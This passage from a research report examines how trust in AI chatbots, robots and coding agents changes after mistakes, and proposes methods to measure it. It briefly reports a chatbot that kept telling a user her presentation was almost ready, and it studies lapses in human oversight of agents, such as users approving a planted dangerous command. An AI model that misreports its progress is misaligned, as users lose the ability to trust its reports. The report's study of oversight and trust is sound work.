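Admitting an error raised all three ratings, though ability recovered only partly. Explaining the choice raised only the ability rating, and benevolence fell further. Students reacted the same way to the robot and the human. Everyone heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. Blaming the sensor may also have worked unusually well, because some students did not regard it as part of the guide. Still, the fall in benevolence ratings was reasonable, because students had learned that the guide would put speed before their safety.

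Users sometimes see a chatbot's mistake as dishonesty rather than incompetence. In its headline about the "seventeen" exchange, Futurism accused ChatGPT of trying to "gaslight" its user. The chatbot that kept telling a business owner her presentation was almost ready also looks dishonest, whatever the technical cause. An apology that would be enough for a miscount may do little for a user who thinks the chatbot lied.

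### What people prefer, how they rate trust and what they do

An apology that people like doesn't necessarily make them trust the system. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) measured only preferences, by asking 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies from a chatbot to a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot had given her stereotyped career advice, cited an article that didn't exist or got the time of a booking wrong. It then said only "I'm sorry", expressed sympathy for the harm it had caused or explained the cause. The correction that followed was always the same.

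People preferred the explanation overall and in the booking case, but they preferred sympathy in the stereotyped advice case. They had no reliable preference in the invented article case. The explanation there, that the chatbot produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, is accurate, but it also implies that the chatbot will invent other sources. One participant would not have been angry about a single invented source but would probably have stopped using the chatbot, expecting another.

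Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in a chatbot after a real conversation with it. They recruited 120 people, though their statistics imply they analysed about 102. Participants chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page, or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 when the web page corrected it and 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did. All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts.

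Sen and Lee conclude that chatbots should correct their own mistakes. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that self-correction restored lost trust. Nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error, and every group received a correction. Many participants probably learned of the error only from the correction, so they had no earlier loss of trust to recover from. A chatbot that corrects itself only after its user objects might gain less trust by doing so.

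*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust before and after a robot's failure, and again after the robot tried to repair that trust. The four-legged robot fetched foam blocks and counted bricks for 30 university students. On a 0 to 100 scale, average trust was 76.5 after a successful delivery, 57.0 after a failed one and 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The apology therefore recovered 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task, and it recovered 38% in the counting task.

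After the robot apologized for the failed delivery, ratings of its warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This makes sense because the robot had been polite but had not yet performed any better. The experiment had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway.

Naderi and colleagues also asked the students whether they would give the robot another chance. 90% said yes after one failure, and 63% after two. These answers are closer to behaviour than trust ratings, but the students gave them at the end of a laboratory task. None of the three experiments recorded whether people kept using the system in their own lives.

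### When the mistakes continue

Verbal repairs become less effective when failures are repeated. In *Three strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert tested all four verbal repairs on 240 people who worked with a robot, according to a University of Michigan press release on Innovation Toronto. After three mistakes, each followed by a repair, none of the four had fully restored trust. Webb and colleagues point out that the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover between them.

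The benchmark would also predict this result. For someone with p = 0.9 and S = 10, three failures should lower trust to 0.69, and an apology doesn't remove them from the record. But Sen and Lee cite research in which people ended up trusting robots more than they had at the start if the robots demonstrated an improvement in performance.

In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, summarised on the online research archive CPS-VO, there were three violations, and the success of a repair also depended on people's attitudes. Attitudes mattered most after the second violation, and they affected promises more than any other repair.

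### Does one serious failure destroy trust for good?

Bie, Wang and Long (2026), in *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, a review of psychology in human-computer interaction, state that a single major failure can cause "permanent trust collapse", but they cite no study for this. An earlier review, *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), states that even one mistake can cause a loss of trust but does not suggest that the loss is permanent.

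Publicity for the three-strikes experiment also suggested that lost trust could be permanent. The University of Michigan quoted Esterwood's warning that robots risk losing trust "in a way that can not be recovered", and the World Economic Forum (2023) republished it. But the experiment involved three failures, not one, and found that trust was not *fully* restored, which is far from showing that it was destroyed.

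A permanent loss of trust after one failure is possible, but none of the recent experiments lasted long enough to test for it. The firefighting game took about 20 minutes, a session with Drew about half an hour, the two military missions about 12 minutes each and the construction tasks at most two hours. Dreyfuss and Raux checked whether parents used the chatbot Dewey in the three weeks after they read its mistakes, but they had no comparison group that saw only good answers and didn't measure trust again. Bie and colleagues acknowledge that research on close relationships between people and machines lacks long-term studies.

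A permanent loss of *use* is easier to explain. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, Esterwood points out that users may never find out that a robot has improved. The same problem slowed the return of Gao and Lee's simulated operators, and it may keep someone who has deleted a chatbot from ever returning.

### How much trust should a repair restore?

A repair can also restore too much trust. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time but its user believes it is right 90% of the time. With S = 10, one wrong answer lowers the user's belief to 82%, which is close to the chatbot's true accuracy. If an apology then raises that belief back to 90%, the user is overtrusting the chatbot again.

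Users can easily make this mistake with chatbots because chatbots apologise so readily. By Bayes' rule, an apology should raise a user's estimate of a chatbot's accuracy only if a chatbot that has overcome the fault is more likely to apologise than one that hasn't. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user objects will do so whether or not it has overcome the fault, so the apology is no evidence about its next answer. Users may still treat it as evidence. One of Drew's users took the self-correction as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but Drew hadn't learned anything, because the researchers had planned the correction as part of the experiment.

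Kox and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible, and that losing some trust after a malfunction is useful. Webb and colleagues suggest that a team may need only "good enough" trust, which also reduces the risk of overtrust. For information tasks such as counting, Naderi and colleagues recommend that the robot show a photograph or confidence score, so that a worker can check the result instead of relying on an apology.

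A good repair after the "seventeen" exchange would tell the user that the voice mode often miscounts letters and suggest a way to check. The user could then trust its letter counts less but keep relying on the written answers that had served them well for a year. If the developer later fixed the fault, the user would need to see correct counts for new words, because a correct recount of "seventeen" would show only that the chatbot can change a disputed answer.

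## Do sudden losses of trust help or hinder appropriate reliance and oversight?

Someone who stops using a chatbot after one odd mistake may be overreacting to the evidence and still end up better off. A sudden loss of trust helps if unreliable systems make such mistakes much more often than reliable ones and the user has a better alternative. Otherwise, it mostly makes people miss out on good answers.

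### When does it pay to drop a tool?

Suppose a user gets 80% of a certain kind of question right without help, and stops using an AI tool for the next 20 questions after it makes a mistake. On average, they will get 16 right on their own. Relying on the tool would have given them 19 right answers if it were 95% accurate, but only 12 if it were 60% accurate. Stopping therefore loses them three right answers in the first case and gains them four in the second.

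The user doesn't know whether they have the good tool or the poor one, so the result depends on how often each kind makes mistakes. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 users who all react this way, 900 with the good tool and 100 with the poor one.

| Good tools that slip | Poor tools that slip | Users who drop a good tool | Users who drop a poor tool | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
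| 2% | 20% | 18 | 20 | +26 |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 10 | −14 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 10 | −230 |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 5 | −250 |

Dropping the tool pays here only if poor tools slip more than 6.75 times as often as good ones. The threshold is so high because there are nine good tools for every poor one. If g is the share of good tools, the threshold is

3g / [4(1 − g)].

When half the tools are poor, it drops to 0.75, because the average tool is then right less often than the user, so even leaving at random would help.

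The earlier examples of human projection fall on either side of 6.75 times. A poor system whose errors didn't match what people find difficult failed only twice as often as an able one, but a weak model that shared a product name with a strong one failed easy tasks 20 times as often. An absurd mistake is therefore a good reason to stop using a system if it shows that a weak model is answering, but usually not otherwise.

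How well the user would do without the tool matters just as much. Someone who would get only half the questions right alone would lose nine correct answers by giving up the good tool and two by giving up the poor one, so no single error could make giving up either tool worthwhile.

Users can also keep the tool and check its answers. Suppose checking lets them find and correct 70% of the tool's errors and never leads them to reject a right answer. Out of 20 questions, they then get 19.7 right with the good tool and 17.6 with the poor one, compared with 16 when they work alone. Checking takes time, and real users sometimes reject right answers. But on these figures, a loss of trust helps more if it leads users to check the tool's answers than if it leads them to stop using it.

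### How a failure can restart checking

People who work with a reliable machine often stop checking it, which researchers call complacency. They may then miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error). Both errors are forms of automation bias. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

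Seeing the machine fail can work better than practice. In the 2008 study *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the others.

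The students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

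The warning alone did little, since four in five of the students who received only the warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. After that one real failure, the warning-only group did almost as well as the other group.

Seeing missed alarms did not protect students against a false diagnosis, though. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who avoided this error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who made it. But one in five of the students who made the error had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

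Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave some participants false diagnoses during training. These participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. The researchers infer that operators need to experience failures of every main function during training.

If chatbot users react the same way, someone who catches a chatbot miscounting letters will start checking its counts but not its claims about medicines. This narrow reaction has advantages, because the students kept using an aid that was usually right while watching the part that had failed. The experiment can't show how long their vigilance would have lasted, since the analysis covered only 23 students in one test session. The aid's failures were also ordinary missed alarms, so the experiment is evidence that seeing errors is useful,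 but it didn't test whether seeing absurd errors is.

### Why distrust can land in the wrong place

Because people project human expectations onto AI, they react most strongly to mistakes that look elementary, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. Errors that look plausible are harder to catch. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands on a developer's behalf. Of these users, 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% said their agents often produced plausible but wrong output.

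Developers don't seem to object to coding agents more often when the code is riskier. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real coding-agent sessions from public software projects. When agents wrote at least 99% of the code that developers saved, an automated scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when developers and agents shared the writing. Yet developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts in both cases. The comparison is rough, because a scan finds only certain kinds of weakness and developers can object to anything, including the agent's style.

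People can also distrust the wrong system, as when they hold one government algorithm's failure against another, or an older model's mistake against a newer one. A user who switches to a competitor because of a counting error may end up with a chatbot that counts better but is less reliable about medicines.

Still, an odd mistake can be a useful warning. Without feedback, an absurd answer may be the only error a user notices. If it makes them check everything, they may also find hidden errors. How much this helps depends partly on whether systems that make more absurd mistakes also make more hidden ones, which none of these studies measured. It also depends on which answers people check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

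A sudden loss of trust also does little harm when the user distrusts the AI only on the task it failed and can easily do that task without help. The bank customers studied by Følstad and colleagues mostly limited their distrust to the failed task.

### What chatbot users do when something goes wrong

Records of real conversations suggest that users usually try to fix a problem. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An AI model labelled each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results. The study defined "friction" as anything that slowed a user's progress and found it in 49.7% of conversations. Much of it was mundane, and users' own vague requests often contributed. Hallucinations were the source in only about 8% of the conversations with friction.

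In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to resolve it, for example by correcting the chatbot or rewording the request. When they corrected a factual error, the exchange led to clarification, refinement or learning 76.8% of the time. Users who notice an error can therefore improve the work instead of abandoning it.

Users were also less likely to use answers unchanged when more was at stake, doing so in 21% of trivial tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones, such as contracts with legal liability. They substantially reworked answers in 60% of "consequential" tasks, one level below high-stakes, but in only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they more often asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues warn that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. Asking for an explanation can be a form of checking, but a weak one when the same chatbot supplies the explanation.

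In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify users' replies in two collections of chatbot conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that ran until 2025. Of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, users simply carried on. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address, so users rarely had a source to inspect.

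If one doubtful answer made people suspicious of everything that followed, scrutiny should persist from one reply to the next. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to check or challenge the chatbot if they had done so in their previous reply, but mostly because some conversations contained much more scrutiny than others throughout. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned the chatbot in at least 70% of their replies. Within a single conversation, the effect of the previous reply ranged from about −3 to +4 points, depending on which conversations Biswas and Lin included, and reached about 8 points with a correction for short conversations.

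So questioning one answer makes users, on average, only slightly more likely to question the next. This is some evidence against a general collapse of trust, but most of the answers they questioned were presumably not absurd. Neither study measures how often users leave, as the listener who deletes ChatGPT after the "seventeen" exchange does. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see users abandon a chat session, and Biswas and Lin could count only answers that received a reply.

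### Overseers can't walk away

An ordinary user who distrusts a chatbot can close it, but a caseworker whose job is to review an AI's decisions has to keep monitoring them, because the decisions keep coming and some are wrong. Rejecting good decisions also does harm, often to someone else, such as a claimant who waits longer for a payment.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims a week and gets 50 wrong. An overseer has time to examine 200 of them closely and catches 80% of the errors in those. If they choose the 200 at random, they catch eight errors. One week, the system gives a claimant's age as 212, and the overseer spends all 200 checks on claims where age matters. If 10% of those decisions are wrong, they catch 16 errors. If only 2% are wrong, they catch about three. Whether an odd error helps or hinders oversight therefore depends on whether the claims it leads the overseer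 to check are wrong more often than average.

If the overseer instead rejects all 1,000 decisions, staff have to decide the claims by hand. If they get 10% wrong, there are 100 errors instead of 50, and everyone waits longer.

The EU's AI Act addresses the opposite problem, over-reliance. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements don't guarantee that an overseer will notice any particular error.

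These rules don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those just mentioned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus left the Act's core obligations unchanged. But it weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must support the development of that knowledge.

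Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot do so, and most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned about failures still overlooked the first fault the system missed. Seeing failures helped more than warnings did, at least for failures of the same kind. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite bias, towards rejecting good output. An overseer who rejects everything after one absurd mistake isn't showing automation bias, but isn't overseeing the system well either.

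### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents give many people a version of the overseer's job. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, long asked its users by default to approve each action, though they could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

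Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The reasons for interrupting only partly support that interpretation. By the company's own AI-based classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

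Automatic approval rose gradually, with no sign that users generally pulled back after mistakes. But averages can hide individuals who suddenly return to approving every step manually, and the users who reach 750 sessions don't include anyone who quit earlier after a bad mistake.

Giving up is more common among people who know little about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices may have still trusted the agent but given up because they didn't know how to correct it. An AI model judged expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent, so some of the difference may come from how expertise was measured.

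Careful checking of one part of an agent's work doesn't always extend to the rest, just as the students' checking of their diagnostic aid was specific to one function. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among less careful reviewers, which is not a reliable difference.

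Developers who knew of problems with agents did not supervise them more closely either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably didn't make anyone careless, since developers who give agents more freedom may encounter more problems. But the finding suggests that hearing about failures is a weak safeguard, as it was for the students.

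People may approve actions mainly out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers, with one clearly dangerous command among the requests in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, with a rate of about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

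An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic published the results to justify that decision, and the testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the test can't show whether people who learn that they approved one become more alert to the next, as the students did after overlooking their first fault.

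## How should evaluations measure sudden losses of trust?

Most studies of trust in automation measure it once, with a questionnaire at the end of the session, according to Yang and colleagues. A single score can't show a sudden loss of trust, because someone whose trust collapsed and then recovered can finish with the same score as someone whose trust never changed.

Evaluations that measure trust only at the start and end can miss sudden losses in between. In the construction experiment by Naderi and colleagues, students' ratings of their trust in the robot fell by 19.5 points out of 100 at its first failure and by 20.1 points at its second. Yet their average rating was 65.3 before they worked with the robot and 61.0 at the end, a drop of only about four points.

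A final score also can't show whether a loss of trust was warranted. On the benchmark, a fall from 90% to 82% after one mistake is right for a user with S = 10 but almost four times as large as it should be for one with S = 40. Most questionnaires ask how much people agree with statements such as "I can trust the AI", and nobody can convert the answers into a probability.

Trust scores also predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much participants said they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, partly because they found experts harder to approach.

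### What each instrument records

Researchers have several alternatives to a final questionnaire, but each can change the behaviour it is meant to record.

| Measure | What it records | How measuring can alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | General attitude to the system | People may form an opinion only because someone asked |
| Rating after every answer | When the attitude changes | People pay more attention to each mistake, and they get tired |
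| Advice-taking | Whether advice changes an answer | People work out their own answer first |
| Betting | Confidence, with money at stake | People take more care, and payouts reveal who was right |
| Delegation | Whether people hand over the task | People can't accept part of an answer |
| Checking | Whether people verify an answer | A "check" button suggests that the answer may be wrong |

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item trust scale that McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI applications in 2025, along with a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The three-item version is short enough to repeat during a session. To compare trust with the benchmark, researchers also need a question with a numerical answer, such as "How many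 of its next 100 answers to questions like this will be right?"

When people rate their trust after every event, the wording of the question matters. In the self-driving experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, ratings fell after a single video of a failure and rose again after the next success. Participants may have been rating the last video as much as the car. Asking how they expect the car to perform in the future makes this less likely.

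Frequent questions also interrupt the task. To find behaviour that could replace surveys, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues searched data from an earlier robot experiment and found two promising signs of a drop in trust, which they report in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*. Repeated questions may also tire participants. Biswas and colleagues found that participants changed their estimates in about 37% of the first three trials of each task but in only 29–33% of later ones, though some may have settled on an opinion. Researchers can test how much the questions affect people's use of the chatbot by asking them of a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves.

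Researchers usually measure reliance through advice-taking, in which participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and can then revise their answer. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to do so. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, an assistant argued that a budget was too high, and the researchers counted how many people then rejected it. That count doesn't depend on a correct answer, so it can show influence but not appropriate reliance. Advice-taking also differs from ordinary use, because many people ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own.

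If an evaluation uses bets to measure trust, the bets should depend on the kind of trust being tested. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used an investment game with a chatbot, like the one Mathur and Reichling ran with robot faces. The amount people send reflects whether they expect the chatbot to be generous, so someone who has just seen it miscount letters has no obvious reason to send less.

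Researchers could measure how accurate people think a chatbot is by having them choose between winning a prize if its next answer is right and winning the same prize with a known probability. Someone who chooses the chatbot when the known probability is 70%, but not when it is 80%, believes the chatbot is right between 70% and 80% of the time.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which a user accepts the system's answer as is, from consultation, in which the user takes ideas from the system but makes the decision. A yes-or-no choice about delegation misses this difference. A user who used to copy a chatbot's answers but starts checking them after it makes a mistake has lost some trust, but a record of whether they opened the chatbot would show no change. Measuring how often they check answers would show this loss, as long as the stakes and the effort of checking are the same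 before and after the mistake.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that use only cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to correct advice after first being wrong:

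switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep a correct answer against wrong advice:

correct answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

The table applies both measures to invented data about questions with two possible answers. It shows one group of users before a slip and two ways they might react.

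| | Before the slip | After it, if they distrust all advice more | After it, if they check better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Switched to the advice | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Kept their own answer | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct final answers out of 70 | 48 | 36 | 54 |
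| Share of all disagreements in which they switched | 74% | 34% | 60% |

After the slip, users who distrust all advice end up with 12 fewer correct answers, while those who check advice better end up with six more. A simple count of switches would not show this difference, because both groups switch less often.

Adding the two measures helps to tell these reactions apart. Someone who switches 30% of the time, regardless of whether the advice is right, scores 0.30 for relative AI reliance and 0.70 for relative self-reliance. The sum is 1 for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, however often they switch. In the table, the sum is 1.20 before the slip. It stays at 1.20 with general distrust, which has made these users more cautious but no better at recognising errors, and rises to 1.56 with better checking.

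In the original experiment, Schemmer and colleagues analysed the responses of 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right about half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 39%, compared with 30% for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Relative self-reliance was 69% and 72%, respectively. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of seven, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

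Participants without explanations switched in 30% of cases when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly ignored the advice whatever its quality. The sum of only 1.01 is evidence against the researchers' interpretation of the 72% as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice.

Both measures leave out errors that the chatbot and the user share, such as when a chatbot endorses a user's misconception. Many definitions of overreliance would include these cases. Evaluations should report them separately.

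The measures also need a lot of data. Participants each judged 16 reviews and were right about 55% of the time on their own, which left only about four cases per person for each measure. One different decision could therefore move a person's score by 25 points. This much data is enough to compare groups but not to detect a sudden change in one person.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal, not an established standard. It combines the instruments above to test whether a slip causes an abrupt loss of trust and whether that loss helps the user.

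1. Record expectations. Before participants use the chatbot, ask how often they expect it to be right on several kinds of task, and how often they would be right alone. Ask too what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one, which gives each person's S.

2. Let people build experience. Give them about five tasks a day for three weeks, with the chatbot's accuracy under the researchers' control. Let them ignore the chatbot, consult it or delegate to it. On a random selection of tasks, ask for an answer before and after the advice, to calculate the two reliance measures.

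3. Insert one slip at a random point, somewhere between the 10th answer and the 60th. An early slip shows how new users react, and a late one shows how experienced users do. People who haven't yet reached their slip also provide a comparison for those who have.

4. Vary the slip's oddness separately from its harm. Asked for a morning train to Vienna, the chatbot could either misread a complicated timetable or recommend a bus in Sydney. Independent judges should confirm that both answers are equally useless, and estimate how likely a competent person would be to make each mistake. Only after the slip should participants learn whether it has cost them part of their bonus. The same mistake can then be harmless for some and costly for others.

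5. Include groups that see no slip, get no feedback or have a human adviser. The first shows how much trust would have changed anyway, for instance through fatigue. The second shows which slips people notice unaided, and researchers must delay its payouts until the end so that the money doesn't reveal the answers. The third gets the same advice from a person, which shows whether people judge machines more harshly.

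6. Use a reliable system and an unreliable one, with accuracies of, say, 95% and 60%, and choose tasks that people get right about 80% of the time alone. Keeping the first system and dropping the second is then the better choice.

7. Follow people for at least 50 answers after the slip and contact them again a month later. Fifty is a minimum, because bets in the confidence experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues had not recovered after 45 normal questions.

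Evaluations should measure behaviour as well as collect ratings in the human-adviser group. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's advice nor the human advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

### What to report

Evaluations should report six quantities, which the table illustrates with invented results. Most of these results are for users of the reliable system that made an odd slip after 40 answers, 38 of them right.

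| Quantity | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Excess fall in trust | Fall in belief minus the benchmark update | 14 − 2 = 12 points |
| Share who switch | Share of current users who stop after the slip, minus the share who stop over the same period without one | 22% − 6% = 16 points |
| Change in reliance | Each of the two measures after the slip, minus its value before | −0.40 for AI reliance, +0.40 for self-reliance |
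| Spread | Fall in belief for unrelated tasks, divided by the fall for the failed task | 3 / 14 = 0.2 |
| Trials until return | Further tasks before a person who stopped uses the chatbot again | Half return within 12 tasks |
| Difference between systems | Share who switch because of a slip by the unreliable system, minus the share for the reliable one | 24 − 16 = 8 points |

The benchmark update in the first row assumes that users began with p = 0.9 and S = 10. After 38 right answers and two wrong ones, their belief should be 94% and S should be 50. One more failure should then lower the belief to 92%. A negative excess would mean people reacted too little.

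For comparison, spread in the betting game was about 0.6. Some spread is reasonable. Researchers could estimate how much by measuring how well the system's errors on one task predict its errors on another.

If researchers average the time users take to return but count only those who come back, a slip that drives many users away for good can seem to have a short-lived effect. Survival analysis includes the others as "not yet returned". Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

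The last row shows whether the reaction is useful. If a slip drives people away from both systems equally, it doesn't help them tell the two apart. Even a positive difference doesn't guarantee a benefit. The benefit also depends on how common each kind of system is and how well people manage without one.

### Analysing individual records

A hurdle analysis can distinguish a small loss of trust across a whole group from a collapse in a few people. It separately estimates the share of people whose trust changes and the average size of the change among them. These results would be 100% and eight points if everyone lost eight points, but 10% and 80 points if only one person in ten lost trust and each of them lost 80 points. Researchers should compare both results with those of the no-slip group.

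Evaluators also have to decide how far a rating must move to count as a change, since people round their answers. Biswas and colleagues repeated their hurdle analysis with minimum changes of one, two and five points, and the pattern held each time.

A change-point analysis looks for a break in one person's record. When the researcher knows the moment of the event, the method is simple. Dhuliawala and colleagues used a version of

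bet = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·(1 after the bad run, 0 before) + noise,

where t is the question number. β₁ captures a steady drift and β₂ captures the jump.

Without the drift term, a gradual decline can look like a step. Because the moment of a break is unknown, the analysis tests every possible position and keeps the best one only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. If the slip causes trust to collapse, breaks should cluster just after it. Any breaks in the no-slip group are false alarms.

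Each participant has to supply enough reports for researchers to detect a fall in trust. Suppose someone's reported belief varies randomly around its true level, with a standard deviation of about ten points. With five reports before the slip and five after, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 18 points. With 20 on each side, they have the same chance of detecting a fall of about nine points. These figures assume that the moment of the slip is known and that the random variations are independent, so real studies would need more reports. A participant who encounters the slip at the 40th answer, and who reports a belief after every second answer, would supply enough reports for the second case.

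The number of participants a study needs depends on what it compares. With the sample sizes below, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | People needed |
|---|---|
| 15% stop using the chatbot after a slip, against 5% without one | About 140 per group |
| 10% stop after a slip, against 5% without one | About 435 per group |
| A slip adds 20 points to the share who leave an unreliable system, but only 10 points for a reliable one | About 415 in each of four groups |

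Collapses in trust may also be rare. If one person in 100 reacts this way, a study needs about 300 people in the slip group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, usually spread over several groups.

Testing every combination in the protocol at once would take 40 groups. A first study could compare no slip, an ordinary slip and an odd slip on each of the two systems, which would take six groups and roughly 2,500 people. Later studies could add harm, missing feedback and human advisers. Recruitment also matters, since 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used people without relevant expertise, and many used tasks in which participants had little at stake.

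### Run-time testbeds and simulated users

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a testbed that estimates trust while people use a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. It scores the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and reports overtrust or undertrust when the gap exceeds a threshold. About 85% of the trust score's weight is on whether the user accepts each answer, and the rest is on ratings. The trustworthiness score depends on an observer, who records good and bad events and can secretly add flaws to the answers.

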